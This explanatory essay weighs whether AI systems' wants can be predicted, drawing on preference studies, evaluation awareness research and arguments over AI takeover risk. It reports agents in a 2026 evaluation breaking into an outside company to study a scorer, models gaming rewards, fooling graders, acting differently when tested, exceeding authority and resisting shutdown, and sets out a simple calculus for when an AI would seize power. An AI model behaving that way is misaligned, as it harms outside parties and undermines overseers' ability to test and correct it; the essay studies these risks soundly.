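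A model's choices may not fit any set of scores. It could prefer a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog, and a dog to a parrot. If it chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a circle like this. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets did. Circles were more common in smaller models, and the fitted scores predicted their choices less well. The largest models also tended to follow their scores when they could answer freely. When asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, for example, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

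GPT-4o's scores implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly.

That denial illustrates the main criticism, that a model's answers depend on how one asks. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' judgments shifted with the order of the options, the method of questioning and the surface form of the text. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a way to test for this by rewording a dilemma, such as a choice between two treatment programmes, without changing what is at stake. Eleos AI Research, which interviewed Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic, found that simple prompt changes could make the model insist that it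 was a person or deny that it had any welfare.

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would come out as indifferent. This is sensible for estimating an overall ranking, but a real decision comes in one order and one wording, and an average over wordings may not predict it. *Multiple latent orderings* suggests that a model has several rankings instead of one noisy one. If so, a forecaster also has to know which ranking a situation will bring out.

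A utility function that fits a model's answers well in one format may also fit poorly in another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much a person would pay for various items. The gap between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. These were judgments about somebody else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own.

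### From choices to conduct

You can test whether an animal prefers honey to strawberries by seeing whether it will walk further for honey. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a version of this test on seven language models. They first fitted a ranking of outcomes for each model, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. Then they gave the models writing tasks, such as an essay or a translation, and presented each task as a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

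Other language models judged the entries in pairs without knowing what the sponsor had promised. They preferred the entry written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Because that interval includes 50%, there is no clear evidence that the models writing the entries worked harder for outcomes they had said they preferred.

The models could have done better work. When the researchers urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The models also didn't ignore consequences altogether. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, their entries beat those written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. If the models had just not believed in the sponsor, the harmful causes shouldn't have mattered. But post-training directly discourages helping with harm, so the models may have been reacting to the mention of harm and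 not to the prospect of causing it.

The fitted rankings therefore predict further answers to the same kind of question well. Zhou and Ackerman also describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted what the models refused and which donations they recommended, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

Tests are more informative when the model gets what it chooses. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. The models favoured technical jobs over real estate and explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The models also liked leisure, which the researchers couldn't explain by any training objective. Someone forecasting from the training signal alone would probably have missed that preference.

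Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025, and included the option of doing nothing. The model rated 87.2% of harmful tasks below doing nothing, compared with 7.9% of beneficial ones. It is reasonable to expect similar choices about similar tasks, but all the tasks tested were things a user might type into a chat window.

Asking a model what it would do seems to be a poor substitute for testing its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with their measured behaviour and finds the descriptions generic. A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour less well (a score of 0.24) than other models' answers about *themselves* did (0.35). The answers seem to reflect roughly how AI systems behave in general, but very little about how one model differs from another. Fine-tuning a model on records of its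 own behaviour can improve its predictions about that behaviour, but it also changes the behaviour.

### Two copies with nothing to do

In all these tests, researchers wrote the list of options. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4 without a list, by connecting two copies of the model and giving them an opening instruction such as "You have complete freedom". This is closer to the ice cream problem, because the model has to come up with something to do.

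In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the two copies soon discussed consciousness and the nature of their existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or similar themes, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages that stood for silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. In about 13% of automated safety tests, the same thing happened within 50 turns, even though the model had a specific, sometimes harmful, task or role.

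Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it was unexpected and that it had not trained for it on purpose. Two of its researchers, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, discussed the finding in an interview titled *Claude Finds God*. Fish wasn't too surprised that two copies of a model would push each other to some extreme, but he said of this one, "I would not have guessed that." People outside the company had already posted similar conversations with earlier Claude models. Both researchers had seen some of these, but had assumed they took much more prompting to produce.

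Scott Alexander had offered an explanation before the interview, in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. He argued that the model has a slight bias towards spiritual subjects, too small to notice in an ordinary answer, which grows as each copy builds on what the other has just written. Small differences between tendencies would then matter a great deal. If two tendencies started out equal, and one grew by 10% every turn and the other by 5%, the first would be about ten times as strong as the second after 50 turns. A developer who tested the model for only a few turns could hardly tell which would become stronger.

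But the explanation doesn't fully fit what happened. One of the interviewers pointed out that a tendency that feeds on itself should become more and more manic, whereas these conversations eventually calmed down into silence. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation would have given the wrong prediction at several points. For instance, someone who had seen only the early turns might have predicted ever deeper philosophy.

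It isn't clear that the model wanted any of this. When Anthropic let the two copies end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual part began. If the model had wanted bliss, it would presumably have stayed. It may have drifted into spiritual talk because it had run out of things to say and couldn't leave, and adding one option usually prevented that.

The pattern also didn't last. For its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 of these conversations with each of several models and recorded how each conversation ended.

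| Model | A characteristic ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Spiritual bliss disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. A forecaster who had watched Opus 4 closely would have predicted its behaviour well, but not that of its successors. Anthropic is unsure whether these differences amount to personalities or are only habits of style.

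### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares think tests like these can't answer the most important question. Engineers can test an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone or to resist being changed, but their conclusions have to remain true once it is strong enough to do both. Their method therefore has to work "on the first try".

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere before the craft arrives, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they didn't anticipate the conditions well enough. But they can try again. They also have a precise theory of how spacecraft move, just as nuclear engineers know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs out of control, whereas nobody knows the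 corresponding threshold for an AI.

Part of the difficulty is a lack of evidence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an online essay that argues for optimism, describes an AI that could replace people with puppets that tell it how helpful it is. A model that wants praise might do this and one that wants to help wouldn't, but their answers will look the same until they get the chance. Describing the puppets to the models would provide some evidence, but Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason not to rely on it.

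Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between the time before AIs can resist control and the time after. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, yet it can't take over the world. They argue that AIs will pass through a long stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. During that stage, people can find and correct problems. They add that people already give models new tools every day and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill anyone. A coworker who brings biscuits to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody takes that seriously without specific evidence.

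Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about gradual progress with a story about people who try to enslave young dragons. In the story, it makes little difference whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because they will roast their owners once they mature. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody has any experience with dragons, but that developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them.

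That record is good evidence about visible faults, such as the sycophancy in GPT-4o, which became obvious within days. But the story is about wants that a system has a reason to conceal until it is stronger. A long middle stage gives people more time to notice such a want, but only helps if the want leaves some sign they can detect. The example of the colleague with the biscuits is reassuring partly because we know a lot about colleagues.

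### Widening the options in small steps

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes moving in small steps from tasks where developers can check an AI's behaviour to tasks where they can't. Developers would first train an AI on research tasks that take a human expert about a year, where they can still check that it follows instructions. They would then ask it to build a system that people can trust with two-year tasks, and ask that system to build the next one. After ten doublings, the tasks would represent about a thousand years of expert work. Each system's tasks would differ only slightly from the previous system's, so each forecast would only have to cover a small change.

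The animal that wants a mix of calories and sweetness shows why small steps could help. An experimenter could not work out *a*, the weight the animal puts on calories, from its choices among natural foods. Suppose the experimenter can make new foods that are all as sweet as sucralose (4 on the earlier scale) but have fewer and fewer calories, and offers the animal a choice between each one and honey, which scores 3 for both calories and sweetness.

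| Calories in the new food | The animal prefers it to honey if *a* is |
|---|---|
| 3 | below 1 |
| 2 | below 1/2 |
| 1 | below 1/3 |
| 0 (sucralose) | below 1/4 |

If the animal goes back to honey at two calories, *a* must be above one half, so the animal won't prefer sucralose to honey. If it still prefers the new food at one calorie, *a* is below one third. There is then a 75% chance that it will prefer sucralose to honey, assuming every value of *a* was equally likely at the start. The experimenter can make this forecast without any sucralose, and it is much better than the one the natural foods allowed.

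However, the experimenter had to know that calories and sweetness were the two things to separate. If the animal also cared about something that stayed the same throughout the series, the experimenter would learn nothing about it. The experimenter could also see which food the animal ate, whereas it is much harder to tell whether an AI followed its instructions on a two-year research project.

In the proposal, the previous AI does this checking. The essay suggests two ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Many one-year agents could work together to grade a single two-year agent. Or the supervisor could already have the answers to questions the new system must work out, such as the outcomes of past events it is asked to forecast. The essay argues that the jump in ability then does no harm, because supervision effort grows with it.

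Critics reply that the overseer at each step must already be trustworthy, which is what the procedure was supposed to achieve. One reader recalls a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to position itself so that it only appeared to, fooling the human graders. An AI could similarly learn to write arguments about safety that fool its graders. Another reader points out that software can check whether a model cheated on a programming task by altering the tests, but no such check exists for whether a change to an AI will make it follow instructions more faithfully.

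Yudkowsky and Soares make a related objection in their book. They think that an AI would have to exceed humanity's geniuses to solve superintelligence alignment, and that nobody should trust such an AI before someone has solved it. Adler notes that any scheme for catching failures early must itself work the first time it matters. He is a little torn, because he feels some such scheme ought to make things safer, but he wouldn't want to bet on it with such high stakes.

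The essay's author accepts that everything depends on the first system in the chain. That system only has to do one-year tasks similar to those it trained on, and the author sees no strong reason to expect it to stop following instructions on such tasks. It could try to build a successor that secretly served its own ends, but that would mean disobeying instructions on a familiar kind of task.

How much this helps depends on whether errors shrink or build up along the chain. If each system has a 95% chance of producing a successor as trustworthy as itself, and nothing repairs a failure, the chance that all ten steps in a chain succeed is about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. The author expects errors to shrink, because an AI that mostly follows instructions can help build one that follows them more reliably. The critics expect errors to grow, because each system rewards its successor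 for any behaviour it can't tell apart from obedience.

The proposal does replace a forecast about a superintelligence with one about a system that people can test much more thoroughly. They would still have to find out whether that system wants to follow instructions or only wants to appear to. A one-year project to build another AI would also give it some control over what the next system learns, an option that ordinary tasks don't offer.

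### When a model recognises a test

Every forecast of this kind assumes that the model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. That may not hold if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

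Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations of some kind, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of the tests, developers will see it misbehave in 7.9% of them, which is close enough to the true rate to alert them to the problem. If it recognises 95%, they will see it misbehave in only 0.5%. The average recognition rate can also be misleading, because some tests are easier to recognise than others. A test that asks the model to fix some code looks like ordinary use, whereas one that offers it control over an army is easier to recognise, and developers most need to learn how the model would respond to such unusual offers.

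Bowman said in the same interview that, from early on, models had shown signs of treating tests differently, and that he hadn't seen a really obvious increase. He was less worried about models that say they suspect a test than about those that play along without saying so. In one test, Claude found evidence of flagrant wrongdoing in someone's inbox and emailed it to an obviously made-up address for an investigative reporter. Models can recognise that such an address won't reach a journalist, so Bowman took the email as a sign that Claude was acting out a story. He concluded that such tests are informative but "less predictive of real world behavior than we might think".

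A model that recognises a test can therefore distort a forecast in either direction. A model trying to pass will look better than it is, while one that treats a far-fetched scenario as fiction and plays the villain may look worse. Developers can make their tests more realistic, but a capable model may also get better at spotting them.

Testers can also check whether a model recognises a test without saying so. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic now looks for this unspoken awareness in a model's activations and studies what happens when it suppresses those activations. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour probably depended partly on knowing it was being tested. This method relies on finding the right activations, the same problem auditors face when they search a model for hidden objectives.

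### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated independently and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

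This fits the coarse forecast that a model rewarded for passing tests may look for ways to pass them without doing the work. It would have been much harder to predict what exactly the agents went after, or that they would attack an outside company to get it. METR's conclusion about wants is also an inference from behaviour. An agent that cares only about its score would study the scorer, but so would one that wants to do the task properly and is unsure what it requires. The two would behave differently once they understood the scorer and could get a high score without doing what its designers intended.

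The incident also weakens the assumption that developers can offer options safely in a test. The evaluation was supposed to be closed, but the agents found an option that its designers hadn't meant to include. As agents become more capable, the most revealing tests will be harder to isolate from the outside world.

Two months later, OpenAI acted on a forecast from tests. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. To make this decision, OpenAI only had to expect that a model that exceeded its authority in tests would also do so for customers, which didn't require knowing what the model wanted.

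Nobody can check that expectation against the model's behaviour in public use unless OpenAI releases the model. The expectation was still reasonable, because the fault had appeared directly in the tests. If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed, the result would have been harder to interpret, since it could have passed either because it respects its limits or because it had recognised the tests.

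## What follows if the wants cannot be predicted

Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can predict what a powerful AI will want. They also believe that such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone, but this doesn't follow from unpredictability alone. If we know nothing about a stranger's wants, we don't usually conclude that the stranger will murder us. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on claims about what nearly all wants have in common.

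### An unpredictable aim with a predictable outcome

Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A powerful AI will want something other than what its developers intended, and nobody can say what.
2. Keeping people alive and well is hardly ever the best way to get whatever it wants.
3. It can usually get more of what it wants by controlling more resources and by preventing people from switching it off.
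4. A superintelligent AI would succeed at both.

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the second step with the example of an AI that wants truth. People express truths, but on any concrete measure of truth, something else would produce more of it. Even an AI that liked the particular truths people tend to express could get more of them without human conversations. And if it did farm people for truths, those alive today wouldn't be the ones who took the fewest resources to feed.

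Researchers call the third step *instrumental convergence*, meaning that systems with very different final wants have reason to pursue many of the same things along the way. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and one that wants to paint barns red both need energy and materials. Each will achieve less if someone switches it off or retrains it to want something else, so each has a reason to prevent this even if it doesn't value its own survival.

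Yudkowsky and Soares think we can predict the outcome even if we can't predict what the AI will want. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, they compare this to predicting that an ice cube will melt or that someone who buys a lottery ticket won't win. We know an ice cube in a warm room will melt, even though we can't say where a particular water molecule will be in an hour. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has about 14 million combinations, so we can be nearly sure a ticket will lose without knowing which combination will win.

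Their book also tells stories about Mink, a fictional chatbot that a company trains to keep users engaged. Scott Alexander retells them in his review on Astral Codex Ten. In the simplest story, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages, and forces them to chat all day and say how delighted they are. In another, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and makes some. Mink might also find that strings of gibberish set off its engagement detector better than conversation does, or it might come to like angry partners best. Mink's aim differs in each story and people fare badly in all of them, though the writers chose which stories to tell.

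Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't claim to be certain that AI would kill everyone. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to what one might say on seeing a friend lift a vial of poison. Soares told Clearer Thinking that his prediction applies to AI built with anything like modern methods and our current understanding. Scott Alexander guesses that their institute puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at around 95% to 99%.

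### Counting possible wants

We can be confident about the lottery because the machine gives every combination the same chance. Nobody thinks training picks wants this way. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) objects to an argument that Carlsmith discussed in a report on scheming. The argument is that a great many goals could lead an AI to fake good behaviour during training, while only a few would make it sincerely well behaved, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a faker.

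Belrose and Pope reply with a parody about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. A network could get all 992 right and still give any of the 19,999 possible sums as its answer to each of the other 99,999,008 pairs. Addition is only one of these possibilities, so someone who counted them would expect the network to fail on new pairs, but real networks do generalise to pairs they haven't seen.

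Training can also reach bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new examples. The parameters of these networks were often close to those of ordinary networks. In one case, ordinary training passed by many such solutions and ended at a network that got 98.5% of new examples right. The number of possible wants is therefore of little use without an estimate of how probable each one is.

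*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a May 2026 post, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. Suppose an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a random straight line joins two points on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the line. If you choose the two endpoints at random, it is 1/3. If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2. If you choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle, it is 1/4.

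The same thing happens with the animal that puts weight *a* on calories and prefers sucralose to honey when *a* is below one quarter. If every value of *a* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that it prefers sucralose is 25%. But suppose that *a* is the square of some quantity *b* in the developing brain, and that every value of *b* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Then *a* is below one quarter whenever *b* is below one half, and the chance is 50%. If the weight on sweetness, 1 − *a*, is the square of *b* instead, the chance is about 13%. We can't work out which answer is right from a list of possible animals, because it depends on how their brains develop.

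### A small target

None of those answers is tiny, but people who find the counting argument persuasive think that only a very small share of possible wants are compatible with our survival. One reader of the May 2026 post asked whether we should give even odds to a superintelligence spending its time building anime catgirls. Hardly anyone would, even though there is no agreed way to weight the possible wants. The reader argued that almost any weighting will make friendly wants rare unless we put very specific information into it. On this view, anyone who expects training to produce friendly wants needs a positive reason.

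The post's author answered with an example about legs. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet it turned out not to be very hard for a selection process to produce clever animals with legs. The author doesn't claim to know how hard it is to create a selection process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill us.

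Training gives some reason to expect a friendly AI, since developers reward helpful behaviour and pre-training teaches models what people mean by help. The reader accepted this and offered some numbers, which were admittedly the first that came to mind. The chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly might have thousands of zeros after the decimal point. Pre-training might raise it to about 20%, and post-training to perhaps 50%. If those numbers are roughly right, the count of possible networks barely affects the final answer, which depends on what training does.

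The addition example may also make training look more reliable than it is, because addition is a simple rule and networks have an inductive bias towards simple rules. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay argued that a simple want needn't be a good one. The simplest possible want might be something like maximising blackness, and a clever enough AI with that want could still score well by scheming. The reader granted that deception takes more computation than honesty, but thought that any powerful AI would be capable of it.

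Another reader brought up CoinRun, a game in which randomising the coin's position in 2% of training levels taught the agent to go for the coin. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but the agent learned the sensible one. This is a good answer to the claim that training will fail simply because many wants fit the data. It is weaker evidence about an AI that can plan to deceive, which the CoinRun agent couldn't do.

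Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their objection to counting can't support a number that low, because if counting possible wants is uninformative, it leaves us without an estimate. Their other reasons include the claim that networks behave like collections of shallow circuits, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. That claim has been a weaker reason since 2024, now that models reason at length in text.

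### When seizing power would pay

One reader of the optimistic essay defended Yudkowsky's confidence by analogy rather than by counting. The last digit of 139!, the product of every whole number from 1 to 139, has to be 0 because one of those numbers is 10, even though it might seem reasonable to give each digit the same chance. Similarly, water in a hollow sphere collects at the bottom, even though the bottom is a small part of the surface. The reader thinks Yudkowsky has noticed something like gravity acting on AI systems, and that it is hard to stop seeing once someone has pointed it out.

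Instrumental convergence is the best candidate explanation for why AIs with different wants might behave similarly, but it applies more strongly to some wants than to others. Carlsmith points out that power mainly helps an AI that wants particular outcomes and has enough time to benefit from the power. For example, a power station would not help an AI that wants some staples in the next five minutes.

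Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that an AI will have a huge mix of preferences, and that at least one is likely to be open-ended, meaning that a little more matter and energy could always satisfy it slightly better. If each preference independently had a 5% chance of being open-ended, an AI with 50 preferences would have a 92% chance of having at least one open-ended preference. Carlsmith doesn't think the book gives a strong argument for expecting so many preferences. An AI that cared only about some odd version of reward would have just one, with a 5% chance of being open-ended by the same assumption.

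He takes more seriously the worry that developers will give AIs long-term aims on purpose, because people want help with projects that last for years. But a company that wants to make money over the next ten years has no obvious reason to build an AI that cares about distant galaxies.

Even an AI with an open-ended want may decide against seizing power. It might fail and lose what it has, or it might be averse to the methods it would have to use. As a simplified version of Carlsmith's account, suppose an AI makes the attempt only if

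*p* × gain > (1 − *p*) × loss + aversion,

where *p* is its chance of success. Let the gain be 1, the loss 10 and the aversion 0. With a 99.9% chance of success, the left side is 0.999 and the right side is 0.01, so the AI tries. With a 50% chance, it compares 0.5 with 5 and doesn't. If its aversion were 2, it wouldn't try even if success were certain.

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that takeover would have almost no downside for the AI, so any benefit would be enough to motivate it. That may be true of a vastly superhuman system, but it is much less plausible for earlier systems. But aversion may offer less protection than the formula suggests. An AI that hates lying might look for a way to take over without lying, and a more capable AI will have more ways to choose from. This is known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem.

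Carlsmith also notes that the argument applies to an AI with exactly the right long-term values, which would also have a reason to take control, since it could then do more good. The incentive to seize power therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict the AI's wants, though their unpredictability matters for what the AI does with the world afterwards.

### Whether anything could count against the theory

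Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about training should also predict something about today's models. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence that already exists. But they say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, yet always find that new evidence fits their theory. Barnett and colleagues compare this method to theology.

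The theory's defenders make some predictions, and others follow from what they say. For each one, we can ask what evidence would have counted against it.

| Prediction | What would count against it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Models will find ways to score well without doing the task | Models that never exploit faulty rewards | Came true, but people knew about this long before |
| Models' drives will only mostly coincide with helpfulness | Years of use without serious lapses | Came true, but human-like drives could also explain the lapses |
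| Models will behave strangely on inputs unlike their training | Sensible behaviour on nearly all such inputs | Mixed: jailbreaks work, but instruction-following carries over to new languages |
| New options will bring out wants that training left open | Capable agents that keep rejecting harmful new options | Undecided |
| A superintelligent AI will kill everyone | People surviving after someone builds one | Unknown until it is too late |

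Most of these predictions could have failed, so the charge is too strong. But the ones that came true are only weak evidence for the theory over its rivals. One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues described a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Anyone who knew of such experiments could have predicted, without any theory about alien wants, that language models would exploit their rewards too.

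Carlsmith similarly complains that people who worry about alignment often count a model's bad behaviour as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. This breaks the rule for updating odds. Suppose the probability of a serious incident in a given year is 80% on the pessimistic theory and 40% on its rival. An incident would double the odds on the pessimistic theory, so a year without one must lower them, in this case to a third of their previous value.

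A terrible result can change the odds of the pessimistic theory much more than a clean one. If a model would do something terrible in 2% of tests on that theory and 0.1% on the rival, one terrible result multiplies the odds by 20, while one clean result lowers them by only about 2%. This partly justifies Soares's decision to put more weight on failures. Still, a hundred clean results would reduce the odds to about a seventh of their starting value, provided the model wasn't behaving well just because it had recognised the tests.

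The charge is strongest against that proviso. If someone explains good behaviour as a disguise, good behaviour can no longer count as evidence against their theory. Another reader defended the theory by saying that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable. This could well be true, even if nobody can test it in time. But people who argue this way can't also treat the failures of today's models as strong confirmation.

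Carlsmith adds that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons a person can recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He hadn't yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a strange long-term goal, but he warned this could change fast. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 don't seem to be such a case, if METR is right that they were mainly trying to understand a scorer.

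### A narrower forecast

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, thinks it quite plausible that AIs built with current methods will have alien motives. He doesn't think this dooms us, because developers need to know whether an AI will reject options for seizing power on the inputs it will actually receive, not what it would do with the universe.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of AI that someone might try to build. A "sovereign" AI wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so they could let it shape the whole future without being able to correct it. A "corrigible" AI doesn't want everything people want but still doesn't take over. Carlsmith accepts that small errors in a sovereign's values could be disastrous and that current methods aren't good enough to build one. He therefore wants developers to aim for an AI that follows instructions safely.

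Carlsmith compares recognising a picture of a cat with producing the most cat-like image possible to show why this tolerates more error. A classifier with a slightly odd concept of a cat will still get most photographs right, even unfamiliar ones. A system that searches for whatever best fits that odd concept may produce something no person would call a cat. Carlsmith thinks that rejecting a forbidden action is more like recognising a cat. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining actions for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action possible.

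An AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If honesty would have kept the AI from seizing power, schmonesty may do so too, as long as the two concepts also match in the opportunities for power that the AI actually gets. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether a far-fetched case counts as lying and still both be trustworthy with money. Developers can also limit which opportunities the AI gets and raise its abilities in small steps, testing thoroughly before they trust it with more.

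This forecast is narrower, but it may not be easy. Carlsmith admits that alien motives make it harder for people to predict how an AI will apply its concepts in a new case. His comparison with cats also leaves out deception. A classifier doesn't pretend to recognise cats to mislead its developers, but he is very worried about AIs that might mislead theirs. There may also be a deeper conflict if someone wants an AI to make them money for ten years without breaking the law, because the law will often rule out ways of making money.

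Yudkowsky and Soares's main answer is that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike those in its training, because it would be smarter and have more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable.

The standard would also have to be far higher than for cats. If an AI had 1,000 opportunities to do something catastrophic and a 99.9% chance of rejecting each one, independently of the others, it would reject them all only 37% of the time. Carlsmith hopes that if some copies of an AI go rogue, people can use the rest to help deal with them. That works only if the copies don't all fail on the same input, which they might, because they share the same parameters.

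He calls reliance on alien motives "an extremely scary situation". He thinks it might work, but he also thinks we should try extremely hard not to bet on it. If we can get earlier AIs to help safely, he wants them to look for a way to build superintelligence that doesn't depend on such motives.

### How much unpredictability each conclusion needs

In his review, Alexander argues for acting on much less than near-certainty. He puts his probability of disaster below 25%, and thinks it is hard to find assumptions that put the chance of the full nightmare in the next decade below 5% to 10%. He also admits that people say similar things about falling sperm counts and dying insects, and that if the world had acted on every such warning, it would have changed everything dozens of times. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people. So a risk that is hard to rule out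 doesn't by itself settle how drastic the response should be.

The conclusions people draw from unpredictable wants range from ordinary caution to near-certain disaster. They also differ in what they require us to be able to predict.

| Conclusion | What we can't predict | What we must be able to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Test and monitor AIs before giving them new powers | Whether they would misuse those powers | That misuse could do serious harm |
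| Don't rely on an AI's wants alone where a mistake would be permanent | Whether it would reject every dangerous option it meets | That it would meet some |
| Takeover is a substantial risk, say 10% or more | Whether the AI's restraint would survive a real chance of power | That some powerful AIs will have long-term aims and such chances |
| Disaster is nearly certain, say 95% or more | Which harmful want the AI will have | That almost any want training might produce would lead to takeover and leave no place for people |

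Even modest uncertainty about what an AI will want is enough to justify caution, but near-certainty of disaster requires knowing enough to be confident about every step that leads to it. Suppose there are five steps: the AI's wants differ from the intended ones, at least one is long-term and open-ended, that want outweighs whatever holds the AI back, its attempt to pursue the want succeeds, and it then has no use for us. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 59%. For disaster to be 95% likely, each step would need a chance of about 99%, unless there were other routes to disaster.

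*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI takeover is plausible, but finds the book's arguments compatible with any probability of takeover from 10% to 90%. To justify a higher probability, someone would have to show that the wants that training is likely to produce all have the same fatal consequence, which is itself a forecast about what training does. Showing that an AI's wants are even harder to predict than we thought would not be enough.
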